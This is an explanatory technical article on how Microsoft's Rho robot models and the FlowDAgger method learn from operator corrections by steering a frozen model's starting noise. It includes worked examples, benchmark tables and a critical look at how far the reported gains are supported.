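Kolobov, the head of the project, was more cautious in his remarks to TechTalks than the article that quoted him. He warned that learning one task could make the model worse at others "unless care is taken to combat this". In January, he was therefore treating this forgetting as a problem that the developers had to manage.

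TechTalks described one remedy, without quoting Kolobov directly. The system can pool the data it collects and update the model at regular intervals, so that the model trains on its earlier experience again. Suppose a robot spends the morning inserting plugs and the afternoon packing toolboxes. If the model trains on each plug correction as it arrives, every update pushes it towards inserting plugs, and the new data includes nothing to preserve its skill at packing. An update at the end of the day can include examples of both tasks, along with older recordings.

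Because of the delay, a robot corrected at nine in the morning may repeat the same mistake until the evening, and the operator has to keep stepping in. More frequent updates would shorten the wait, but each would use fewer examples unless the developers mixed in older data. Kolobov did not say how often the model is updated, and neither he nor Microsoft published a test of how well pooling prevents forgetting in Rho-alpha.

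Updates at regular intervals are also hard to reconcile with Microsoft's later promise, on the labs page, of learning "without an explicit retraining cycle". Gathering data, training on it and deploying the new version is a retraining cycle, even if it runs automatically every night. Microsoft may have meant only that customers would not have to retrain the whole model themselves. FlowDAgger fits that weaker reading because it leaves the large model unchanged and trains a small network to steer it.

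## July 2026: how a correction changes the model

With FlowDAgger, Murray and colleagues freeze all the weights of the large model and steer it by choosing its starting noise. A small added network, called the latent policy, learns which noise to supply in each situation.

### Choosing the noise instead of drawing it

A flow-matching model produces an action chunk in K small steps, each of which follows the same formula:

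x(k+1) = x(k) + Δt · v(x(k), t, s)

Here x(0) is the starting noise w, x(K) is the finished action a, and s is everything the policy receives about the scene and the task. The network outputs v, which is how fast and in what direction x should move at time t. The step size Δt is 1/K, or about 0.1 for robot models, which typically use about ten steps. Only w is random, so for a given s, the choice of w determines the action.

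In a toy model, an action is a single number, the distance in centimetres that the hand moves to the right. For the present scene, the network has learned v = 1 − x, and it takes two steps of 0.5. Starting from noise of 0.4, the first step gives 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7 and the second gives 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.85. For any starting noise, the action is 0.75 plus a quarter of that noise.

In normal operation, the noise comes from a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The toy robot therefore moves 0.75 cm on average, and about two-thirds of its movements are between 0.5 and 1 cm. If 0.95 cm is the right distance, the model can already produce it, but only when it draws the right noise by chance.

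### DSRL: finding good noise by reward

Researchers first steered large robot models through their noise with reinforcement learning. *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method called DSRL. A small network outputs the noise, the frozen model turns it into a movement, and the robot carries it out. In the real-robot tests, the reward depended only on whether the task succeeded. Over many attempts, the small network shifts towards noise that leads to success.

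The training software only runs the large model forwards, so it does not have to calculate updates back through all ten steps. It also does not need access to the model's weights, which means a customer could in principle steer a proprietary model over the internet.

On a real robot arm, DSRL raised a small policy's success at putting a cube in a bowl from 2 out of 10 attempts to 9 out of 10 after about 40 practice runs. With π0, an earlier 3.3-billion-parameter model from Physical Intelligence, success at switching on a toaster rose from 5 out of 20 attempts to 18 out of 20 after 80 runs.

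DSRL finds good noise by trial and error, so it works only if the frozen model sometimes completes at least part of the task. Wagenmaker and colleagues found that DSRL could steer even a policy trained on clumsy demonstrations, as long as the policy showed some task-solving behaviour. But if a robot jams the plug against the rim every time, the reward is always zero and DSRL has nothing to learn from.

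A person could end the search at once by showing the robot the right movement with a 3D mouse, but the small network needs a noise rather than a movement.

### Running the flow backwards

FlowDAgger uses action inversion to convert the operator's corrected actions into starting noise. When the operator takes over, the software records the corrected action and calculates which starting noise would have made the frozen model produce it.

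In the toy example, the robot moved 0.85 cm and the operator corrected this to 0.95. For the last step to end at 0.95, the middle value x(1) must satisfy x(1) + 0.5 × (1 − x(1)) = 0.95, which gives 0.9. The same calculation for the first step gives a starting noise of 0.8. Running the model forwards from 0.8 confirms this, giving 0.9 and then 0.95.

A real network offers no such algebra. Rearranging the formula gives

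x(k) = x(k+1) − Δt · v(x(k), t, s)

and the unknown x(k) appears on both sides. One shortcut is to evaluate v at the known value x(k+1) instead, in a single explicit reverse step. In the toy model this gives 0.95 − 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.925 for the middle value, where 0.9 is right. Repeating the shortcut for the first step gives noise of about 0.89, from which the model produces a movement of 0.972 cm. The operator asked for an extra 0.1 cm and would get 0.122.

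FlowDAgger uses the shortcut's answer as a first guess. It puts 0.925 into the right-hand side and gets 0.9125, then puts that in and gets 0.906, then 0.903 and 0.902. This procedure, called fixed-point iteration, halves the error each time in the toy model. In general, each round multiplies the error by at most Δt · L, where L is the most that v can change when x changes by one unit, so the procedure is sure to converge if Δt · L is less than 1. Murray and colleagues use five rounds for each of the ten steps. Inverting a chunk took about half a second on a high-end consumer graphics card.

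The researchers also tested how much the extra accuracy matters. They inverted 29 chunks from a simulated assembly task with π0.5 and ran each recovered noise forwards again. On a scale from −1 to 1, the typical error was about 0.18 with the single reverse pass and 0.04 with fixed-point iteration. A latent policy trained on the single-pass results succeeded in 59% of assembly attempts, compared with 64% for the unadapted model. A policy trained on the fixed-point results succeeded in 87%. On hammering, the success rates were 71% with the single pass and 96% with fixed-point iteration. Two slower methods, which adjust the noise or the whole path until the final action fits, reached 77% to 79% on assembly and 68% to 75% on hammering.

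The shortcut is often accurate enough for image generators because they take hundreds of tiny steps, so v hardly changes between steps. Robot models take a few large steps, and their movements are small enough for the error to matter.

A month earlier, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had put the same inaccuracy to use in *Improving Robotic Generalist Policies via Flow Reversal Steering*. In their system, a person or a vision-language model gives only a rough direction, such as "left", and the software turns it into a straight-line movement. Carrying out that movement directly works badly, but passing it once backwards and once forwards through the frozen model produces a similar movement that suits the scene better, for example one that also dips towards a bowl.

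The two findings are compatible. The reverse pass pulls a movement towards what the model would normally do, which improves a crude hint. But when a skilled operator frees a plug from the rim of its socket, the same pull undoes part of the correction. Tang and colleagues also trained latent policies purely by imitation, as FlowDAgger does. Ten recorded runs and less than a minute of training raised success rates by up to 95 percentage points.

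The fixed-point method also predates July. *UniSteer*, published in May 2026 by Lu, Qin and colleagues, some of them at Microsoft Research, inverts human corrections step by step in the same way. It combines this inversion with a reward, as in DSRL. FlowDAgger has no reward, so to define success for the learning algorithm, people only have to mark which unaided runs succeeded.

### Training the latent policy

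Each correction yields a pair consisting of what the robot observed, s, and the recovered noise, w*. The latent policy trains on these pairs by minimising the average of

‖latent policy(s) − w*‖²

which is the squared distance between the noise it outputs and the noise it should have output. If it outputs 0.4 in the toy scene and the target is 0.8, the loss is 0.16. Training moves the output towards 0.8, and the next time the robot meets a similar scene, its hand moves close to 0.95 cm. The latent policy always outputs the same noise for the same observation, so the robot no longer depends on a lucky draw.

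If the latent policy learned from only a handful of corrections, it would fit those moments closely and might output almost anything elsewhere. FlowDAgger therefore keeps two buffers of examples. One holds the corrections and their recovered noise. The other holds the robot's successful unaided runs and the noise that produced each movement, which the software can record directly. Every training batch draws equally from both buffers.

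The successful runs probably keep the robot's behaviour close to average wherever nobody has corrected it. If the first of these runs start from randomly drawn noise, as in normal operation, the noise has little to do with the scene, so the prediction with the lowest squared error is close to 0. In the toy model, noise of 0 gives the average movement, 0.75 cm. A correction has to pull the output away from there, and a few corrections can do so because they make up half of each batch.

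Collection and training alternate in rounds, as in DAgger, so later corrections start from the states that the adapted policy reaches.

Bagaria and colleagues describe how they built the method into Rho. The method's latent policy uses the image and language features that Rho has already computed, rather than a vision network of its own. It combines them with the position of the arms and outputs 512 numbers of starting noise. Judging by the published dimensions, the policy has roughly 5 million parameters, about a thousandth of the whole model.

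A takeover can begin partway through a chunk. Rho's software then joins the robot's movements to the operator's and inverts the combined chunk, because a single noise has to produce all of it. On the FR3 Duo, a robot with two Franka arms, a chunk lasts about half a second, so the training data can include a little of the robot's movement just before the takeover, which Sirius would have discarded as suspect. The software also runs each recovered noise forwards to check that it reproduces the chunk, and drops the example if the mean squared error exceeds 0.001.

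### What a frozen model cannot learn

If the latent policy could output any noise, it could in theory produce any movement. Lu and colleagues proved that exactly one noise leads to each action in an idealised flow, where the steps are infinitely small and the velocity never changes too abruptly. In a toy example, a 2 cm movement needs noise of 5.

Noise of 5 or more occurs about once in 3.5 million draws, so a network gets almost no training on it. Rho's latent policy cannot output a value beyond ±3, which in the toy model limits movements to between 0 and 1.5 cm. However often an operator corrects the robot to 2 cm, it will not move more than 1.5 cm. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that FlowDAgger has the same limit, and that developers may need more data or may have to change the weights if the right behaviour is far from anything the frozen model produces.

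The more strongly the flow squeezes the noise, the less far a correction can reach. The toy model squeezes it by a factor of 4, so a shift of 0.1 cm takes a change in noise of 0.4. If the factor were 100, the same shift would take a change of 10, far outside the bounds. Strong squeezing is likely where the demonstrations were nearly identical, since the model then learns to turn almost any noise into almost the same movement. Wagenmaker and colleagues expect this where demonstrators move within a narrow range, and the policies that Lazzati and colleagues trained did show little variety. *Not All Policies Are Equal*, a thesis from the University of Washington, finds that a flow-matching model can fit its training data well without having noise that is useful for steering. A model with a high success rate before deployment may therefore still be hard to correct later.

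Some models also fail if the noise's overall size is too large or too small. Long lists of random numbers almost always have nearly the same overall size, so the model trains on a very narrow range of sizes. Liu, Anwar and colleagues at Nvidia (*LoRN*, 2026) measured the effect in world-action models, which generate a short video of the expected future together with the movement. Cosmos3-Edge, whose video noise has 506,880 numbers, failed when the noise was more than 5% larger or smaller than usual. DreamZero-14B still worked with noise at a tenth of the usual size, but failed at 1.5 times the usual size.

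This could be a problem for a latent policy that learns by minimising squared error. When its targets conflict, it learns to output something near their average, which for several random-looking lists is smaller than any one of them. FlowDAgger's results indicate that π0.5 tolerates this, but a model as sensitive as Cosmos3-Edge might not. Liu and Anwar's method controls the size of the noise explicitly. Across three world-action models, using it to steer the video noise raised success rates by an average of 26.2 percentage points, compared with 7.1 for DSRL on the action noise.

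Another objection, from Zhang, Sun and Xiu (2026) in *Beyond Noise Steering*, is that the starting noise mainly selects the overall kind of movement and only indirectly affects details such as the exact point of contact. They add a second control that adjusts the frozen network's internal signals while it generates the movement. On six simulated tasks, attempts took 15% to 25% fewer steps on average than with DSRL. However, the second control learns from reward. FlowDAgger could not train it by inverting corrections, because that yields only a starting noise.

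Murray and colleagues note that the robot improves only in the kinds of situations where someone has corrected it, and that it can learn an operator's consistent mistakes. Inversion may also be less accurate when the scene allows many very different movements.

### Twelve simulated tasks

Murray and colleagues compared FlowDAgger with four other ways of improving π0.5 on tasks from MetaWorld, a collection of simulated manipulation tasks.

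LoRA-DAgger trains a small set of added weights on corrections, whereas full fine-tuning changes all the weights using complete demonstrations recorded in advance. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) multiplies two thin tables of numbers and adds the product to a much larger table of weights. If the large table is 2,048 by 2,048, the thin ones could be 2,048 by 16 and 16 by 2,048, which leaves about 65,000 numbers to train instead of 4.2 million. The added weights still alter how the model responds to every scene.

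Residual-DAgger freezes the model, as FlowDAgger does, but trains a small network to add an adjustment to the finished movement. In the toy example, it would learn to add 0.1 to 0.85. It could also add 1.15 to reach 2 cm, which is out of reach for noise bounded at ±3, but nothing prevents it from adding a senseless adjustment in an unfamiliar scene. The idea has worked well enough elsewhere for researchers to build tools around it. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Compliant Residual DAgger*, use a control device that lets a person nudge the robot gently while its policy keeps running. The fourth competing method was DSRL.

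Each method got 50 additional runs per task. These were demonstrations for full fine-tuning, unaided practice for DSRL, and supervised runs with optional takeovers for the other three. The table gives Murray and colleagues' success rates in per cent, averaged over three training runs with different random seeds. They tested the model from each training run on 25 attempts.

| Task | Frozen π0.5 | Full fine-tuning | LoRA-DAgger | Residual-DAgger | DSRL | FlowDAgger |
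|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly | 64 | 85 | 81 | 53 | 64 | 89 |
| Bin picking | 56 | 76 | 68 | 63 | 76 | 69 |
| Closing a box | 36 | 70 | 52 | 69 | 48 | 59 |
| Coffee pull | 84 | 96 | 68 | 95 | 84 | 100 |
| Turning a dial | 20 | 64 | 88 | 59 | 43 | 75 |
| Door lock | 44 | 48 | 76 | 85 | 28 | 75 |
| Hammering | 40 | 80 | 68 | 56 | 27 | 84 |
| Inserting by hand | 84 | 88 | 72 | 71 | 92 | 99 |
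| Pulling a lever | 28 | 44 | 52 | 37 | 35 | 61 |
| Pick and place | 76 | 80 | 68 | 71 | 60 | 85 |
| Soccer | 24 | 36 | 32 | 28 | 33 | 44 |
| Pushing with a stick | 84 | 84 | 92 | 84 | 73 | 100 |
| Average | 53 | 71 | 68 | 64 | 55 | 78 |

FlowDAgger gained an average of 25 percentage points over the frozen model and came first on eight of the twelve tasks. Full fine-tuning beat it at closing the box, and full fine-tuning and DSRL tied ahead of it at bin picking. LoRA-DAgger won on the dial and Residual-DAgger on the door lock. Murray and colleagues say Residual-DAgger won on the door lock because a small, consistent shift was enough to fix the mistake, which is what an added correction does best. Residual-DAgger was erratic on other tasks. On assembly, it improved for a while and then fell below the frozen model.

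The comparison with LoRA-DAgger and Residual-DAgger is the most informative, because both learned from the same kind of corrections as FlowDAgger. FlowDAgger beat them by 10 and 14 points on average, which suggests that it matters where in the model a correction takes effect. The comparison with DSRL is less fair, because DSRL needs no operator and could practise for longer. Its 50 runs were also fewer than Wagenmaker and colleagues gave it for the toaster.

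Results in any single row should be read with some caution. With 75 attempts, a success rate near 70% has a standard error of about 5 points, so FlowDAgger's 4-point lead over full fine-tuning on assembly could be due to chance. Some figures may be based on fewer than 75 attempts, because every rate for the frozen model, and nearly every one for full fine-tuning and LoRA-DAgger, is a multiple of 4%, as it would be after a single set of 25 attempts. FlowDAgger's success rate for hammering was 84% in this comparison but 96% in the test of inversion methods, which gives some idea of how much results vary between experiments.

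The method also worked with other kinds of model. Cosmos-Policy is a world-action model, so it has no separate noise for the movement. The software changes only the part that represents the movement, but then has to invert the whole combination of predicted images and movement, which is over 100,000 numbers. The latent policy then outputs 64 numbers that summarise the typical patterns in successful noise. On seven MetaWorld tasks, the average success rate rose from 53% to 74% for Cosmos-Policy and from 53% to 79% for π0.5.

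In smaller tests, FlowDAgger raised the success rate of Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 from 60% to nearly 100% on a task of putting cream cheese in a tray, and that of a simple diffusion policy from 48% to about 97% on lifting an object. DSRL levelled off at about 70% on the first task and 80% on the second. Each test used one random seed. In the GR00T test, the corrections came from a scripted program, which is probably more consistent than a tired operator with a 3D mouse.

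### What happens to the other tasks

Full fine-tuning and LoRA-DAgger improved π0.5's hammering but made it much worse at five tasks it already did well. Freezing the weights should protect those skills. Murray and colleagues ran the same test with Residual-DAgger and FlowDAgger. With Residual-DAgger, hammering improved only to 56%, and the average on the other five tasks fell from 96% to 69%. With FlowDAgger, hammering rose to 84% and the average on the other five fell to 88%.

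Most of FlowDAgger's 8-point loss came from the pushing task, where success dropped from 96% to 56%. Success at the other four tasks stayed about the same or improved. The large model's weights were frozen, but its behaviour could still change because the latent policy selected its noise, and for pushing it evidently selected noise that worked poorly.

The loss is at least reversible, because the operator can restore the original model exactly by switching off the latent policy and going back to random noise. After fine-tuning, the developers can only go back to a saved copy of the old weights, and they lose the new skill along with the damage. With FlowDAgger, they could keep a separate latent policy for each task and load the right one, but nothing would be shared between tasks. Murray and colleagues did not test that arrangement. They also measured the effect of only one new task, so it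 is unknown how well a single latent policy would work after a robot had learned ten tasks in a row.

The small size of the latent policy also reduces the memory needed for training. Adapting π0.5 took about 8 GB of graphics memory, no more than the model needs to run. A workshop could therefore train the robot on the same consumer graphics card that controls it.

### Eight tasks on real robots

The real-robot tests used two dual-arm set-ups, the FR3 Duo and a pair of UR5e arms like those in Microsoft's January plug video. Some tasks needed only one arm. The table shows success rates in per cent over 30 attempts, and the number of extra episodes FlowDAgger used for each task.

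| Task | Frozen model | Full fine-tuning | FlowDAgger | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up a block | 73 | 80 | 90 | 5 |
| Stacking glassware | 26 | 53 | 76 | 5 |
| Pushing a button | 60 | 73 | 73 | 10 |
| Moving a slider | 36 | 43 | 66 | 5 |
| Pulling a wire | 40 | 53 | 70 | 10 |
| Stacking Jenga blocks | 76 | 90 | 86 | 5 |
| Packing a toolbox | 13 | 63 | 80 | 10 |
| Inserting a plug | 60 | 66 | 72 | 20 |

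The average success rate was 48% for the frozen model, 65% after full fine-tuning and 77% with FlowDAgger. Packing a toolbox improved most, from 4 successes in 30 attempts to 24, with only ten episodes of corrections. Murray and colleagues write that FlowDAgger beat fine-tuning on every task except the Jenga blocks, but in their figures the two methods tied on the button task. Several of the smaller gains could be due to chance. On the button task, for example, FlowDAgger had only 4 more successes in 30 attempts than the frozen model.

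Inserting a plug, the task Microsoft used in January to illustrate human help, took the most episodes and gained only 12 points. The gain may be small because insertion leaves so little room for error, and Zhang and colleagues expect noise alone to be too indirect for such tasks. The 72% figure can't be exact, because 30 attempts can give 70% or 73% but nothing in between.

These tests show that a few corrections can make a real robot much better at a task. The reason is less clear, because Murray and colleagues did not run LoRA-DAgger, Residual-DAgger or DSRL on the real robots. The advantage over full fine-tuning could come from steering the noise, or from corrections being more useful than demonstrations. The team also tested forgetting only in simulation.

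UniSteer's experiments suggest that reward can add to what a robot learns from corrections. On four real tasks, including folding a towel, Lu and colleagues raised the average success rate from 20% to 90% with about an hour of training per task. DSRL reached 55%, and conventional DAgger, which trained the model directly on the corrected movements, reached 60%. On two of the tasks, they also tested corrections and reward separately and in sequence, with 20 attempts per task. Corrections alone gave a success rate of 82.5%, reward alone 60%, and corrections followed by reward 95%. Reversing the order gave only 80%, which Lu and colleagues attribute to the corrections overwriting part of what the robot had learned by practice.

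## September 2026: the released model and its measured gains

Murray and colleagues had tested FlowDAgger mainly on π0.5, another company's model. Rho was the group's own model, and the group made the latent policy an optional part of it, saved in the same checkpoint as the rest of the model. Bagaria and colleagues released four sets of weights, one for a general model called Rho-base and one for each of three two-armed robots. The YAM Box is common in research laboratories, the UR AI Trainer is an industrial set-up with two UR5e arms, and the FR3 Duo is used in both settings. The team also published the code for training the models on corrections.

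The relationship between Rho and Rho-alpha is less clear than their names suggest. Like Rho-alpha, which Microsoft announced in January, Rho derives from Phi and controls two arms, and Kolobov led both projects. But the technical report on Rho never mentions Rho-alpha, so it does not confirm that one is a later version of the other. The clearest difference is that Rho-alpha used touch and Rho does not. Tess Hellebrekers, a member of the team, tried several ways of adding touch to Rho, but the report does not describe them. Bagaria and colleagues leave touch to future work, explaining that little data has accumulated because few robots have had touch sensors and the sensors are not standardised.

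### Two networks and four stages of training

Rho has 5.2 billion parameters, split between a vision-language model and an action expert as Kolobov described for Rho-alpha. The vision-language model, Phi-Phy, has 4.7 billion parameters, and the action expert has 542 million. Phi-Phy runs once per chunk, and the action expert runs ten times, reusing Phi-Phy's output each time, so the repeated work stays in the smaller network. Inverting corrections should also take little compute, because running the flow backwards involves only the action expert.

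The team trimmed the action expert from 1.65 billion parameters to 542 million. On RoboEval, a set of eight simulated tasks for two arms, the larger version succeeded in 67.3% of attempts and the smaller one in 67.1%.

Training has four stages. The team calls the second "embodiment midtraining" because it teaches the model to control one type of robot before teaching it any particular job.

| Stage | Training data | What the training changes |
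|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Recordings from more than a dozen kinds of robot, plus questions about images | Nearly the whole model |
| Midtraining | 280 to 300 hours of recordings from one type of robot, covering many tasks, plus questions about images | Nearly the whole model |
| Task fine-tuning | About 100 to 2,000 demonstrations of the target tasks | Nearly the whole model |
| Online adaptation | Episodes in which a person can take over, 15 per task on the real robot | Only the latent policy |

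During the first two stages, one training update in ten uses questions about images instead of robot recordings, so that the model keeps what it knew about pictures and language. These questions also seem to help with movement. In smaller trial runs, the RoboEval success rate was 61.0% without any pretraining, 65.2% after pretraining on robot recordings alone, and 67.3% with the image questions included.

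From the third stage on, the model trains only on demonstrations of the target task, without the image questions, and nearly all its weights can change.

### Half the demonstrations for a new task

Bagaria and colleagues measured the effect of midtraining in a simulator called RoboTwin, which supplies demonstrations of 50 tasks for a pair of UR5e arms. They midtrained one copy of Rho-base on 45 of the tasks and left another copy as it was. Then they fine-tuned both copies on the remaining five tasks, using different amounts of data.

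The midtrained copy needed about half as many demonstrations as the other copy to reach the same success rate. It did as well with roughly 140 demonstrations per task, a quarter of the available data, as the other copy did with roughly 275. With about 70 per task, the smallest amount, the midtrained copy did 30% better. Its advantage shrank as data increased.

The saving applies only to demonstrations of the new tasks. The midtrained copy had already learned from about 23,000 demonstrations of the other 45 tasks. On the real FR3 Duo, midtraining used about 280 hours of recordings. If a demonstration lasts 30 seconds, cutting 300 of them to 150 saves an hour and a quarter, so a company would have to teach its robot more than 200 tasks to recover the 280 hours. Midtraining makes sense for Microsoft, which can do it once and give the result away. This benefits owners of the three supported robots,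 but someone with a different robot gets only Rho-base.

The team also tested Rho on inserting a plug with a real FR3 Duo. It succeeded in 18 of 30 attempts without midtraining, 23 after one pass through the FR3 Duo recordings and 26 after two. The increase from 18 to 23 could easily be luck. If midtraining made no difference, a gap as wide as the one between 18 and 26 would occur about 4% of the time. All three versions used the same number of plug demonstrations, so the test supports the claim that midtraining helps on a real robot, but the figure of one half comes from simulation.

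Midtraining also complicates the comparison between Rho and its rivals. Given about 2,000 demonstrations on the BusyBox, Rho and π0.5 both succeeded in 90% of attempts. Given about 150 demonstrations per task on the UR AI Trainer, Rho packed a toolbox in 47% of attempts, compared with 20% for π0.5, and put away small electronic parts in 60%, compared with 40%. Across five tasks on the FR3 Duo, Rho's average success rate was 80%, compared with 50% for Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 and 47% for π0.5.

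Before the UR and FR3 tests, Rho had a stage of training on the exact robot being tested, while the other two models started from their general versions. The UR recordings included the packing of tools and electronics, which is close to both test tasks. On plug insertion, Rho beat the better of the other two models by 20 points. If Rho scored the same 87% there as in the midtraining test, that model scored about 67%, which is more than the 60% Rho scored without midtraining. Much of Rho's lead may therefore come from the recordings rather than the model's design. The distinction matters mainly to anyone hoping for the same lead on a different robot.

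Bagaria and colleagues also say they have not systematically tested how well Rho handles varied instructions or wording. They expect this to matter more as general models such as GPT-6 Astra start to direct VLA models through written instructions, which has already improved some VLA models' performance.

### What changed in the correction method

The fourth stage is FlowDAgger with a few changes from July: Rho bounds the noise, inverts whole executed chunks and discards poor inversions.

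The bound of ±3 matters mainly for unusual corrections. It would have little effect in normal operation, since only about one in 370 random draws falls outside it, or one or two of the 512 numbers that start a chunk.

Lu and colleagues' proof that each action has exactly one noise does not apply when there are ten finite steps. Rho's software therefore accepts any noise that reproduces the executed chunk, even if the robot started from different noise.

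The error limit of 0.001 for keeping an inversion may be strict. In July, inverting chunks with π0.5 left an average error of about 0.0017 after five rounds of refinement per step and 0.0040 after three. The team used three rounds on the FR3 Duo. The two models may not measure movements on the same scale, so the numbers are not directly comparable. Bagaria and colleagues do not report how many corrections the filter removed. It is most likely to remove corrections that differ greatly from the movements the model usually generates, and those may be the ones the robot needs most.

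The report does not mention whether the team kept the July rule of drawing half of each training batch from corrections.

### Six simulated tasks

For the simulated test, the team trained Rho on all 50 MetaWorld tasks but stopped early to leave the policy room to improve. It then adapted Rho to six difficult tasks, one at a time, with 50 extra episodes each. A scripted program that knew the exact position of every object took the place of the operator. The table shows success rates in per cent over 100 attempts.

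| Task | Before corrections | After corrections | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly | 45 | 78 | 33 |
| Pulling with a stick | 58 | 78 | 20 |
| Picking an object out of a hole | 22 | 37 | 15 |
| Inserting by hand | 73 | 86 | 13 |
| Hammering | 92 | 100 | 8 |
| Basketball | 55 | 61 | 6 |
| Average | 57.5 | 73.3 | 15.8 |

Luck in the test attempts could plausibly account for about 5 of the 15.8 points of average gain, so there were enough attempts for the average to be meaningful. Luck could account for the whole gain on basketball. The report gives a single figure per task and doesn't indicate how much the results would vary if the team repeated the training.

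The scripted program took over at a random moment in each episode, whether or not anything had gone wrong, and stayed in control to the end. If those moments were evenly spread, it controlled the robot about half the time, which adds up to about 25 episodes of expert control per task. A person who steps in only when the robot is in trouble would provide much less.

Because the initial training stopped early, the policy would probably have improved with more of it, but the team did not test how much. The gains show that the latent policy can improve an undertrained model, which is a little easier than improving one that has already learned what it can from its demonstrations.

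A second simulated result suggests that corrections add little when a policy is already good. On LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated household tasks, Rho averaged 97.9% after fine-tuning followed by corrections from a scripted expert, the best average of the seven models compared. But in a discussion of the network's design, Bagaria and colleagues report 98.3% for Rho after fine-tuning alone, which would also have ranked first. The 0.4-point gap is small enough to be chance, and the two figures may come from separate training runs, but there is no sign that the corrections helped on LIBERO.

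### Two tasks on a real robot

In the experiment closest to Microsoft's January promise, a person corrected the FR3 Duo robot through a SpaceMouse. In test-tube assembly, the robot picks up a tube and a cork, puts the cork in the tube and places the tube in a rack. In plug insertion, one arm steadies a power strip while the other pulls out an adapter, turns it and inserts it into a second strip.

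The team fine-tuned a separate policy for each task on 150 demonstrations. It then picked ten hard starting positions per task, with objects at the edge of the workspace or turned at odd angles, and ran 15 supervised episodes from those positions. If each episode lasted 30 seconds, the time allowed in the team's other FR3 Duo tests, the 15 episodes totaled 7.5 minutes of movement. A human supervisor could take over at any point, but Bagaria and colleagues do not report how often or for how long this happened.

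The robot made three unaided attempts from each of the ten positions, both before and after the corrections. Progress is the average share of a task's stages that the robot completed.

| Task | Successes before | Successes after | Progress before | Progress after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-tube assembly | 9 of 30 | 21 of 30 | 57% | 82% |
| Plug insertion | 20 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 83% | 97% |

Plug insertion has two stages, picking up the plug and inserting it, and each counts for half of the progress score. The progress figures are therefore consistent only if the robot picked up the plug in all ten of the original failures but could not insert it. The corrections fixed eight of the ten. Microsoft's January video showed the same kind of failure, and these figures now show how the robot did on later attempts.

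The 27-point gain is also much larger than the 12 points that Murray and colleagues got in July from 20 episodes of plug insertion. The new model may account for part of the difference, but a simpler explanation is that the September test measured success only at positions where the person had been correcting the robot.

### How far the evidence goes

The fifteen episodes covered ten positions, with one or two per position, and the test then used the same ten. Bagaria and colleagues acknowledge this, describing the experiment as a measure of how quickly a policy adapts to a known weak spot. The result does not show how the robot would perform from a new awkward position. This may matter little in a factory where a part always arrives at the same bad angle, but in a home or a hospital, performance from new positions matters most.

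The small number of attempts leaves the size of the gain uncertain. For test tubes, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 17% to 48% before the corrections (9 successes in 30) and 52% to 83% after (21 in 30). For the plug, the intervals are 49% to 81% before and 79% to 98% after, so they overlap slightly. If the attempts were independent and the corrections had no effect, differences this large would occur about 0.4% of the time for test tubes and 2% for the plug.

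However, the attempts were not independent, because each position came up three times. If a given policy always succeeds or always fails from a given position, three attempts there provide no more information than one. The test-tube result would then be a rise from 3 positions in 10 to 7 in 10, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 18% of the time. The actual situation is probably somewhere between this case and full independence.

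Using the same positions before and after has a statistical advantage because a hard position is hard for both policies. Each position can add at most three successes, so at least four of the ten must have improved for test tubes and at least three for the plug. The report gives only totals, not results for each position, so it is unclear how widespread the improvement was.

When the team compared Rho with rival models, it ran every model from one starting arrangement before moving on to the next, so that a shifted camera or a change in lighting would affect them all equally. It used a separate procedure for the corrections and does not say whether the old and new policies alternated in the same way. The improvement is probably still real, because results on both tasks improved substantially, but its size is very uncertain.

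Even if the improvement were certain, its cause would be unclear. The corrected policy was trained on 15 more episodes than the uncorrected one, all from the positions used in the test. Fifteen ordinary demonstrations from those positions might have worked just as well, but the report has no such comparison. The closest evidence is July's comparison with fine-tuning on eight real tasks, which did not involve Rho and could not separate the effect of corrections from the effect of steering the noise. Tang and colleagues' gains from ten recorded runs suggest that a latent policy can also learn a good deal from demonstrations. A fair test for Rho would be to train the same latent policy twice, once on 15 corrected episodes and once on 15 demonstrations from the same positions.

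The team also did not report how the corrected policies performed on other tasks, whereas July's experiment covered five. Each Rho policy had already been fine-tuned on one family of tasks with nearly all its weights free to change. The same kind of training had nearly erased π0.5's skill at those five tasks. A copy of Rho fine-tuned to insert plugs has quite possibly lost most of its other skills before anyone starts correcting it with the SpaceMouse, and freezing its weights at that point cannot restore them.

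The skill most at risk from the corrections is therefore the same task from ordinary positions. Before any corrections, Rho inserted the plug in 26 of 30 attempts from a general set of positions. The latent policy trained on awkward positions, but it now chooses the noise for every attempt, including those from easy positions. If the score on the general set fell to 22, the robot might be worse overall despite doing better on the hard set. Thirty more attempts per task would have shown, at least roughly, whether performance from ordinary positions had dropped.

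### Learning between sessions

The team trained the latent policy on the supervised episodes, saved a checkpoint, and ran the scored attempts with that checkpoint unchanged and without human help. In these experiments, Rho learned between work sessions, and a correction did not alter the policy during the movement that prompted it.

The wait between sessions may be short. Each training cycle made 100 updates to a small network, which should not take long, so the software could in principle update the policy several times in an afternoon. Bagaria and colleagues do not say how many cycles they ran or how long each took. The September results support a modest description of Rho-alpha's learning, in which a person supervises the robot for a few minutes, the software trains a small part of the model, and the robot goes back to work with a new fixed version. Because the model still learns in training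 cycles, the results do not demonstrate the stronger kind of learning that Microsoft promised on its labs page.

A fixed checkpoint may well suit a workplace better than a policy that changes with every SpaceMouse correction. The checkpoint can be required to pass an evaluation before anyone relies on it, and if it performs badly, the operator can return to the previous one. A constantly changing policy would change again before anyone could finish testing it.

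The experiment also covered only one batch of corrections per task. A robot at work for a year would collect hundreds of batches from several operators, who do not all insert a plug the same way. It is still unknown whether later batches would keep improving Rho or start to undo what it learned from earlier ones.

No results from an outside group using Rho had appeared in the press or on the wider web by early December 2026, though some may exist in research papers that attracted no coverage. The model had been out for only three months, a short time to set up a two-armed robot and run a careful study. The BusyBox demonstrations, the weights and the code are all public, so the owner of a YAM Box could repeat the fine-tuning, correct the robot from one set of positions and score it from another. That would be the first published test of Rho's corrections on a real robot other than the FR3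 Duo.

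## November 2025 to December 2026: other ways to improve a robot already at work

FlowDAgger leaves the large model unchanged and learns from a few supervised episodes. Over the same period, other developers retrained whole models on a robot's own attempts, pooled the experience of many robots, trained on far more data before the robot started work, or gave the robot instructions in words.

### RECAP: practice, with a label for good actions

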